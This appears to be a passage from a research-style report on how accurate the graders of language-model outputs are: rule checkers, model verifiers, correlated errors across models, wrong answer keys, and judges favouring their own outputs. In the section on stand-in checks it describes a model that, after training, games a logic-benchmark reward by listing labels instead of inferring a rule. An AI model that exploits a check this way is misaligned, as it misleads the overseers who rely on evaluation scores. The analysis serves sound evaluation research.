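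Most of the failures did not involve difficult mathematics. For example, both Math-Verify settings accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Without the failures caused by spaces and punctuation, the default setting would have accepted about 98.6% of the rewrites and the plain-expression setting about 88%.

These percentages don't measure how many correct answers a benchmark loses, because about half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, and real models may produce such variants more or less often. The percentages also depend on the reference answers. Xin added 2,000 synthetic ones to cover rare forms, and without them the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, with the cascade slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

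The cascade never rejected a rewrite it could parse. In every failure it returned no verdict, for instance because it couldn't parse the answer. A benchmark that counts a missing verdict as a fail would hide whether the parser or the comparison rule needs fixing.

The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. Its numerical comparison allows a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, the cascade accepted all 206 with a key of at least 10,000 and none of the 1,081 with a smaller key. The average error rate of 16% doesn't show this threshold, but anyone who read the tolerance in the code could have predicted it.

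Machine translation researchers had the same problem with BLEU, a metric from 2002 that scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human one. The score depends on how the program splits text into words. Suppose the human translation is "It's late." and the machine's is "It's late!" If the program splits only at spaces, one of the two words matches. If it also separates punctuation and the "'s", three of four pieces match. In 2018, Matt Post found differences of up to 1.8 points on BLEU's 100-point scale between common configurations, and released a standard implementation that reports its settings with the score. Similarly, Xin recommends that papers give the checker's name, version, extraction settings and runtime.

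### Error rates of checks and model verifiers

Graders that compare an answer with a key can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi collected the rates of both errors for several graders. They credit the figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, to Cai and colleagues.

| Grader | Material | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
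| Language model verifier | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | Sets with artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Weak model judge | Medical rubric items | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak model judge | Science rubric items | 4.4% | 19.8% |

The first column of percentages is a share of correct answers or met rubric items, and the second is a share of wrong answers or unmet items. A panel of stronger models provided the reference verdicts for the rubric items, so the two rubric rows depend on the panel being right.

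The MATH-500 figures have a surprising effect on benchmark scores. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, and the grader wrongly rejects a share *r* of correct answers and wrongly accepts a share *w* of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

If two models have true accuracies of 70% and 60%, the rule checker would report 62.7% and 53.8%, and the model verifier would report 68.7% and 63.7%. The verifier's scores are closer to the truth because its two kinds of error partly cancel. But it halves the gap between the models to 5 points, while the rule checker preserves almost 9 points. The rule checker is therefore better for ranking these two models if its error rates are the same for both.

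Huang and colleagues found that deterministic checks may not be accurate. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two answers to each question, drawn from four models. GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 answers right or wrong using the questions and answer keys. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels, including some from a fifth dataset on general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.93).

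The researchers then tested three rule-based checkers on the answers of the strongest generator, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives the share of correct answers that each accepted, known as recall:

| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl, mainly string matching | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
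| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

At least 98% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct. The paper's best-known figure is that rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct answers, which matches Verl's average on the four mathematics datasets. The other two checkers rejected 7% to 8% of correct answers.

Math-Verify also rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to take forms the rules don't cover. A benchmark that uses such a checker could therefore understate a better model's lead, however many questions it has.

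Model verifiers varied more. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, accepted between 88% and 95% of the correct mathematics answers, about the same as Math-Verify. A smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted only 72% to 78%, apparently because it overthought some easy comparisons. A small verifier that Ma and colleagues trained specifically to compare answers with answer keys accepted the most, 96% to 98%. When this verifier reviewed only the answers Math-Verify had rejected, the two together accepted more than 97% of correct answers on every mathematics dataset, and at least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

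This is consistent with the 33.6% in the earlier table. Huang and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which can be high even if a grader accepts a large share of the wrong answers. Suppose 900 answers are right and 100 are wrong. A grader that accepts all 900 right answers and 34 of the wrong ones has a precision of 96%, even though it accepts 34% of the wrong answers.

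False rejection figures can also be misread. *TinyV* (2025) examined answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and counted one as correct if two language models both judged it correct. By that standard, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and the checker had rejected them mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. That percentage is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers. For example, if a checker correctly accepted 600 of 1,000 answers and rejected the other 400, including 154 correct ones, it would have rejected 154 of the 754 correct answers, or about 20%.

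Rule-based matchers tend to err by rejecting correct answers, and model verifiers more often err by accepting wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM and the programming tests are exceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. Empty or formulaic text can also fool model judges, including some that do well on ordinary answers.

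### Why running a check again does not reveal its errors

If the cascade's tolerance is too loose and it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, it will make the same error in every one of 1,000 runs. Its flip rate will be zero, just as it would be with a correct tolerance. Rerunning reveals a wrong verdict only if the verdict changes between runs, which happens with some of an LLM judge's errors.

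Finding a check's errors requires information from outside the check. Developers can run it on inputs whose correct verdict is known, as Xin did with the rewritten answers. They can also run two independently written checkers that are supposed to apply the same standard and examine the cases where they disagree, since at least one must be wrong. This misses errors the checkers share. People can also label a random sample of the verdicts. The sample should include passes as well as failures, because developers are likely to hear about a correct answer that failed but not about a wrong one that passed.

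*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that when a model is trained on a checker's verdicts, what developers can observe during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that the checker accepts. The paper's remedy requires separate feedback obtained from audits of correctness.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) note in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that errors in practical checkers tend to be systematic rather than random, which makes them easier to fix once someone finds them. If a checker rejects correct answers that end in a full stop, adding a line of code to remove the full stop fixes that fault for every future answer, whereas rewording an LLM judge's prompt may fix some cases and break others.

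The answer key can also be wrong, and then even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. Rerunning the check wouldn't reveal these errors either, because the key is the same in every run.

### When the check measures a stand-in

Many checks measure something that usually accompanies a quality, because the quality itself is hard to define in code. A teacher who wants an essay to discuss inflation might have a program search for the word "inflation". An essay that says "This essay is not about inflation" would pass, while one that explains why prices rise without using the word would fail. The program performs its search correctly in both cases.

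Correct labels can also be an imperfect proxy for the reasoning a task is meant to test. In one logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model has to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only whether the rule gives the right label for each example. If the examples are trains travelling east or west, a good answer might be that trains with a red carriage travel east. A model can get the same labels by listing each train's direction, but that list can't be used to classify a new train. After training with this type of reward, one model gave answers of this kind on up to 74% of hard tasks.

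The gap between what a check measures and the quality it stands in for matters most when a generator is rewarded for exploiting it. A model that has never been exposed to the check may list labels only occasionally, so its pass rate may be a reasonable guide to how well it infers rules. After training against the check, the same pass rate could instead reflect more frequent label listing.

Formal proofs have a similar problem. Lean is a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, verifies every step of a mathematical proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, we can be confident that the formal statement follows. But someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel doesn't check the translation. An audit of five Lean benchmarks, also described by Gupta and Joshi, produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that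 were impossible to prove.

As with the comma rule, a nonsensical response can pass many format checks. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, gives a score of zero to any response that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it follows.

### Qualities that rules do not capture

No current deterministic check reliably measures whether a summary is faithful to its source. A program can check that every quotation in the summary appears word for word in the source, or that every number does. But a summary can copy each number correctly and attach it to the wrong year, and a faithful paraphrase may share few words with the source.

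Tone and usefulness are even harder to check with a program. Zhou and colleagues mention "write with a funny tone" as an instruction whose standard is unclear. A program can count exclamation marks or jokes that begin with a stock phrase, but those counts are weak evidence of whether the text is funny. Usefulness also depends on the reader. Advice to restart a router may solve one person's problem but be useless to someone who has already tried it.

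No established figure exists for the share of real evaluation criteria that fixed rules can cover. The share depends on the task, and could be close to 100% for arithmetic with a prescribed answer format and near zero for deciding which of two condolence letters is kinder.

Ma and colleagues provide a rough indication of how many requests rules can grade. They filtered about 5 million instructions from educational and question-and-answer websites for questions with short, verifiable answers, and about 1 million remained. That fifth can't be generalized to all requests, because the filtering also removed questions whose websites had no accessible human answer, and the original collection wasn't a representative sample of what people ask language models.

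Rule-based checkers can miss a correct answer even when it is short and the key is known. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on a general science dataset of about 230,000 questions, filtered from a set that Ma and colleagues had selected for verifiable answers. The best checker recognised only 58% of the correct answers.

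## What independence means and how far models share errors

A judge without an answer key may pass a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake itself. How often this happens depends on whether the judge's errors are independent of those of the model it is grading. Errors are independent if, given the true answer, an error by one model makes an error by the other no more or less likely.

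If two models err on shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the items with a given true answer, independence means that both err on *p₁p₂* of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that also covers dependent errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. For two judges that are each wrong on 10% of items, as in the earlier example, the formula gives 1% when *ρ* is 0 and 10% when *ρ* is 1.

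Independence should be defined given the true answer because many graders err mostly in one direction. Suppose two lenient judges each pass 30% of wrong answers and never fail a right one. If half the answers are wrong, each judge errs on 15% of all answers. If their errors are independent given the true answer, both judges pass 9% of the wrong answers, which is 4.5% of all answers. That is twice the 2.25% that multiplying 15% by 15% would give, but only because all the errors fall on wrong answers.

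A judge that is not independent of the generator distorts the generator's score. Judges can also depend on each other, which weakens a panel because they repeat each other's mistakes instead of correcting them. This can happen even if none of the judges has anything in common with the generator.

### Why raw agreement is a poor measure

High agreement between two accurate models is weak evidence that they share errors, because models that are usually right will often agree anyway. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they give the same correct answer to 81% of questions.

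One solution is to look only at questions that both models get wrong, and count how often they give the same wrong answer. If a question has *k* options and models pick among the wrong ones at random, their answers coincide with probability 1/(*k* − 1), or one third for four options.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It keeps all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

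observed = average over questions of Σ_o p₁(o)p₂(o)

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The probability that the first model gives to option *o* is p₁(o), and a₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean more similar mistakes. Using probabilities avoids exaggerating small differences. If one model splits two options 51–49 and another splits them 49–51, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. When probabilities aren't available, the formula uses a probability of 1 for the chosen option.

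### How shared errors change a score

The simplest judge to analyse answers each question itself and marks the generator's answer right if the two match. The generator's score then includes the questions that both models get right and those where both give the same wrong answer:

score = P(both right) + P(same wrong answer)

Its true accuracy also has two parts:

accuracy = P(both right) + P(generator right, judge wrong)

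Subtracting the second line from the first gives the inflation:

inflation = P(same wrong answer) − P(generator right, judge wrong)

Suppose the generator is 60% accurate and the judge 80%, with results that overlap like this:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator right | 58% | 2% |
| Generator wrong | 22% | 18% |

If they choose the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they share a wrong answer on 0.6 × 18% = 10.8% of questions. The generator then scores 58% + 10.8% = 68.8%, which is 8.8 percentage points too high. If each question has four options and each model puts all its probability on the one it chooses, the pair's CAPA is (0.688 − 0.507)/(1 − 0.507), or about 0.37.

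This judge's scores would be inaccurate even if its errors were independent of the generator's. If the errors were independent and the wrong answers evenly spread, the judge would fail the 12% of answers that were correct on questions the judge itself got wrong, so the generator would score 50.7%, more than nine points too low.

The same judge underrates a generator that is more accurate than it is. Suppose a second generator is 90% accurate, both models are right on 78% of questions and both are wrong on 8%, and their wrong answers again coincide 60% of the time. The generator's score is 78% + 4.8% = 82.8%, which is 7.2 points too low. The two generators differ by 30 points in accuracy but only 14 points in score. A generator that always gave the judge's answers would score 100% while being 80% accurate.

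Most judges read the generator's answer rather than apply strict matching. A good argument in that answer may correct a mistake they would have made alone, and a bad one may mislead them. The formula describes only one mechanism and doesn't predict any particular judge's scores.

It also applies to an answer key, which acts as a judge that is wrong wherever the key is wrong. If people wrote the key, the generator will rarely make the same mistakes, so errors in the key mostly lower its score. If a language model wrote the key, the generator is more likely to share its mistakes, and some wrong answers may pass. A deterministic check can therefore share errors with a generator through its answer key.

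### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used existing answers from two leaderboards, covering 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm and 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the chance level, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

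More accurate models shared more errors. In the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both err. The figure rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, however, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, compared with 7 for a shared company and 8 for a shared base architecture.

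Some pairs agreed almost completely when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, for example, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related, so choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to avoid near-duplicates.

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge. Each judge marked other models' answers correct if they matched its own. As in the worked example, every judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models and underestimated that of stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating the error rates of every pair of judge and generator against known answers.

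### Similarity and the scores of real judges

Goel and colleagues tested nine open-weight judges on free-text answers. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and asked 39 models each question twice, with and without the answer options. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

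Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a capable judge tends to be more similar to accurate models, which deserve higher scores. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for three other judges. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain.

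In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although the two judged models' multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. The judge therefore ranked them in the wrong order. It may also have favored Qwen2.5-7B because they belong to the same family, but the correlation holds across models from different families.

Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result. Neither study shows that similarity causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues point out that testing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and that nobody has a reliable way to do that.

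### Models released in 2026

Newer models still share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that programs could grade. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. The correlation was only slightly higher within a company's model family than across families (0.53 versus 0.46 on the easier mix, and 0.40 versus 0.38 on MMLU-Pro). By the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, two models that are each 90% accurate and have an error correlation of 0.46 are both wrong on about 5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

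Chen also tested a larger pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5, on MATH-500. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 problems. If the answer keys are right, no judge from that pool could have supplied the correct answer to any of the 17. However, the rule checkers described earlier reject some correct answers to problems like these, so a few of the 17 may be grading errors.

Two other studies counted identical wrong answers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on questions about images. When two of them were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, but in only 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

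Choosing an answer is a different task from judging one, so these figures don't directly measure judges' errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measures them directly by comparing two quite different kinds of grader on 5,003 items that people had already judged. Each item pairs a submission with one rubric criterion. The decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and Perplexity's Decider, return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reason before they answer.

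For each decision model, the researchers took the 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items with graded scales, then checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same 84 items. The judges gave the same wrong verdict as Jev in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3%. The expected rate is based on how often each judge gave that verdict on other items with the same criterion and human label, so it already accounts for judges that are generally too strict on a criterion. For the Decider, the judges gave the same wrong verdict in 86.5% of cases, compared with an expected 47.9%.

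The overlap was smaller across all of Jev's errors than across its confident errors, which are an extreme sample. On six of the seven sets, the LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong verdict 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected. On the seventh, a set of essays by English learners, the excess was about 9 points, and most of the repetition came from general strictness. The Decider's confident errors on the essays showed no excess. Replacing the LLM judges with more expensive models from the same companies hardly helped with Jev, because the new models still repeated 94.8% of its confident errors.

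These shared errors limited the gain from combining the two kinds of grader. In the combined setup, a decision model graded everything and passed its least confident verdicts to one of the three LLM judges. This was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the confidence cut-off chosen using the human labels.

### Why models might be wrong together

Models could share errors because they learned from the same data. They could also appear to share errors because some questions are harder than others, a question is ambiguous or has one especially tempting wrong option, or the answer key is wrong.

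Two models' errors can be correlated just because both models find the same questions hard. Suppose each model misses 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model's overall error rate is then 25%, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on about 6% of questions. Even if their errors are independent on each question, both are wrong on about 10%, which gives a correlation of 0.21. These errors are dependent by the definition above, and a judge that fails on the same hard questions as the generator is a poor check, whatever the cause.

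Question difficulty explains less about why models choose the same wrong answer. If models guessed at random on hard questions, their wrong answers would match at the chance rate, but on Helm they matched almost twice as often. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major reason why similarity rises with accuracy.

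*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the best test of difficulty and ambiguity together. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, so Kohli could measure human disagreement. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the correlation fell to 0.060. On items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the results still imply a correlation of about 0.30.

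Human ambiguity therefore explains little of the correlation in that experiment. But an item that people find easy can still be difficult for every model, and the shuffling doesn't control for that. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and about half of their wrong answers on these items were "contradiction". The prompt named the three labels without defining them, so the judges may all have understood that word more strictly or more loosely than the people who labelled the items.

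The chance level of 1/(*k* − 1) assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, so tempting wrong options need a different correction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as this assumption predicts. CAPA makes the same assumption, so it can be positive simply because a question has one popular wrong answer.

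Tieman and Markou replaced the assumption with a measured baseline. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. On their scale, 0 means the pair shares wrong answers as often as this baseline predicts, and 1 means complete agreement. The average was 0.167 for the 20% of pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.086 for the 20% whose writing was least alike. Popular wrong options therefore don't fully explain the shared errors. The correction doesn't remove the effect of shared difficulty, though, and it may also remove too much, because a misconception that all 38 models have learned becomes part of the baseline.

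Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem for the leaderboard results because they can make correct answers look like shared errors. Suppose 5% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, and two models make independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. If both models are truly 60% accurate, they will give the same answer on 37% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If both are truly 90% accurate, that figure rises to 78%, because most of the answers marked wrong for both are correct. Wrong keys alone could therefore make agreement rise with accuracy, the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both reported.

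Two audits suggest that this can happen:

- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a manual review of statistics questions that at most one model had answered correctly. The reviewers found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams.
- The audit of image questions found that on 8.9% of items in one benchmark, every readable answer was the same option and the key was a different one. That is similar to the rate of labelling errors that people had found in the benchmark independently.

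Later benchmarks can inherit such errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced some wrong labels to problems with the answer keys in MMLU-Pro, the source of Goel and colleagues' questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates apparent errors into those made by the model, those made by the grader and those in the benchmark itself. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues made that distinction for their questions.

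Wrong answer keys can't explain all shared errors, because some errors can be proved without a key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that when two models accepted the same false claim, both had also accepted the paired true claim in 30% to 78% of cases. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.25.

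Forecasting also avoids answer keys, since events settle the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. But a surprising event makes all sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction. If three models each give an unlikely event a 10% chance and it happens, they have the same large error without sharing any misconception. The comparison with people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone, although the figures for people come from other research.

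None of these studies isolates the effect of shared training data, but *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports some suggestive cases. It examined six problems on which all four models in a panel agreed on an answer that was marked wrong, and attributed the agreement in four of them to a shared convention or rule of thumb. On a physics problem, all four models linked a faint absorption line to the usual hydrogen line, while the answer key named the cold gas between the stars. But on a chemistry problem, the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same energy per gram, a mismatch that could as easily come from a fault in the question.

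The rubric study has similar difficulties. Jev and the LLM judges were stricter on average than the human raters on six of the seven graded sets, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the rubrics didn't mention. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, so the correct label was uncertain. The researchers conclude that their data can't separate these explanations from shared training. The Decider may have a direct connection to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the judges in the comparison, because a closely related model labeled some of the Decider's training examples.

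To isolate the effect of training data, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models on different data and compare their errors on questions with verified answer keys. Commercial models differ in too many undisclosed ways for that comparison, and most companies don't reveal their training data.

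## Whether judges favour their own and related outputs

A judge and a generator have the most in common when they are the same model, as when a company uses its best model both to answer a test's questions and to grade the answers. Self-preference means that the judge rates its own output higher than equally good output from other models. High scores for its own answers are not enough to show self-preference, because the answers may deserve them.

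### Earned and unearned votes

Suppose a model compares 100 of its answers with a rival's and chooses its own 75 times. Whether this is favouritism depends on how many of its answers were better. If 70 were better, and the model chose 63 of those and 12 of the other 30, then 63 of its choices were justified and 12 were not.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the judge's net bias as

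bias = (1 − a)u − a(1 − e)

where *a* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer really is better, *e* is how often it votes for itself in those comparisons, and *u* is how often it votes for itself in the rest. In the example, *a* is 0.7, *e* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.4, so the bias is 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05. The judge takes 12 points it hasn't earned and gives away 7 that it has. Because the two can cancel, Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on *u*.

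A high *u* doesn't prove favouritism. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better will vote for its own inferior answer half the time by guessing, and it is most likely to guess on the questions it got wrong.

### What the early studies left out

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges favour their own outputs, which they called self-enhancement bias, but concluded that they had too little data to establish it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made the effect widely known in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summaries and those by people or the other models. They also asked each model which summary it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% after training on 500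 examples of this recognition task. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

The study had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, a limitation noted in the paper, so GPT-4 may have been right to prefer its own. Panickssery and colleagues offer indirect evidence that some of the preference was unjustified. If, for example, GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 60% of the time, the two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one model must sometimes be wrong. The real scores also added up to more than 100%, but the sum doesn't show which model was wrong or how often.

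The judges' choices also depended heavily on the order of the summaries. Swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged each model's confidence over the two orders. Because Llama 2's choices mostly followed position, its measured preference rests on small differences in confidence.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

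Roytburg and colleagues designed a test that separates favouritism from poor judgement. They take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the same reference, and record the probability that the judge votes for that answer. The question is just as hard, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to prefer. The difference between the two probabilities is the measured self-preference.

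They applied this test to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including Panickssery's, for a total of 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The averages below weight each combination equally.

| Task | Combinations | Vote for own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 33% | −2.5 points | 1 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 38% | 6.6 points | 5 |
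| Translation and truthfulness | 6 | 34% | 7.9 points | 6 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 11 | 39% | 2.0 points | 2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11 | 49% | 6.9 points | 7 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 11 | 33% | 4.4 points | 7 |
| News summaries | 4 | 48% | −20.7 points | 0 |

Over all 54 combinations, judges gave their own inferior answers about 40% of the vote, only about 3 points more than they gave other models' inferior answers. This difference was zero or negative in 21 combinations. It was positive and statistically significant in 28, compared with about three expected by chance. The paper's results show that the test removes 89.6% of the measured bias, although its abstract is worded as if that share remained.

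The remaining excess is concentrated in larger models. On MMLU, the excess for the Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 points at 72 billion. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23.3 points. On AlpacaEval, the three smallest Qwen2.5 judges showed no excess, while the 32-billion-parameter judge had an excess of 11.9 points.

On news summaries from the same collections as in Panickssery's study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more likely to vote for other models' inferior summaries than for their own, the reverse of the original result. This is weaker evidence than the results for mathematics and code, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and two summaries can both be judged worse than a reference without being equally bad. Even in mathematics, one wrong answer may be more convincing than another, but Roytburg and colleagues got consistent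 results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

The part of the bias that the test removes is still a problem, though. Some of it may come from the shared errors discussed earlier, since a judge that makes the same mistake as a wrong answer will choose that answer whoever wrote it.

### Programs as the source of truth

Pombal and colleagues avoided the question of who decides which answer is better by using tasks that a program can grade. They first measure how often judge *J* wrongly passes generator *G*:

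O(J, G) = (failed items that J marks as met) / (all items that G failed)

Their measure of self-preference compares this rate for the judge's own outputs with the average rate for models from other families:

ratio = O(J, J) / average O(J, G)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient with all outputs also gets 1, since its leniency affects both rates. The researchers tested 12 judges on IFEval's instructions, LiveCodeBench's programming problems with hidden tests, and HealthBench's medical rubrics. The table shows results for the largest judge from each family and for GPT-5, with 95% confidence intervals.

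| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
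| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B, had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5's estimate of 1.47 is compatible with a strong preference for either its own outputs or other models'. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 ratios were significantly above 1.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on code, but it was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio can be large because its denominator is small. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. A judge that wrongly passes 40% of others' failures and 60% of its own has a ratio of only 1.5, although the gap is nearly the same (20 percentage points instead of 19) and it makes far more mistakes.

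A strong generator also tends to fail only on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups where it had failures to grade, so difficulty explains only part of its ratio. The evidence for GPT-oss-120B is weaker than the paper suggests, because its ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the hardest group and 1.98 in the next hardest, and neither differs significantly from 1.

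The confidence intervals for the coding results are probably too narrow. They treat each test as independent evidence, but there were about 32 tests per problem, and one faulty program can fail many of them for the same reason. GPT-5 may also misread a problem in the same way when it writes the program and when it judges it. That would raise the ratio even if GPT-5 gave its own work no special treatment, and the study has no comparison with another model's program that contains the same mistake.

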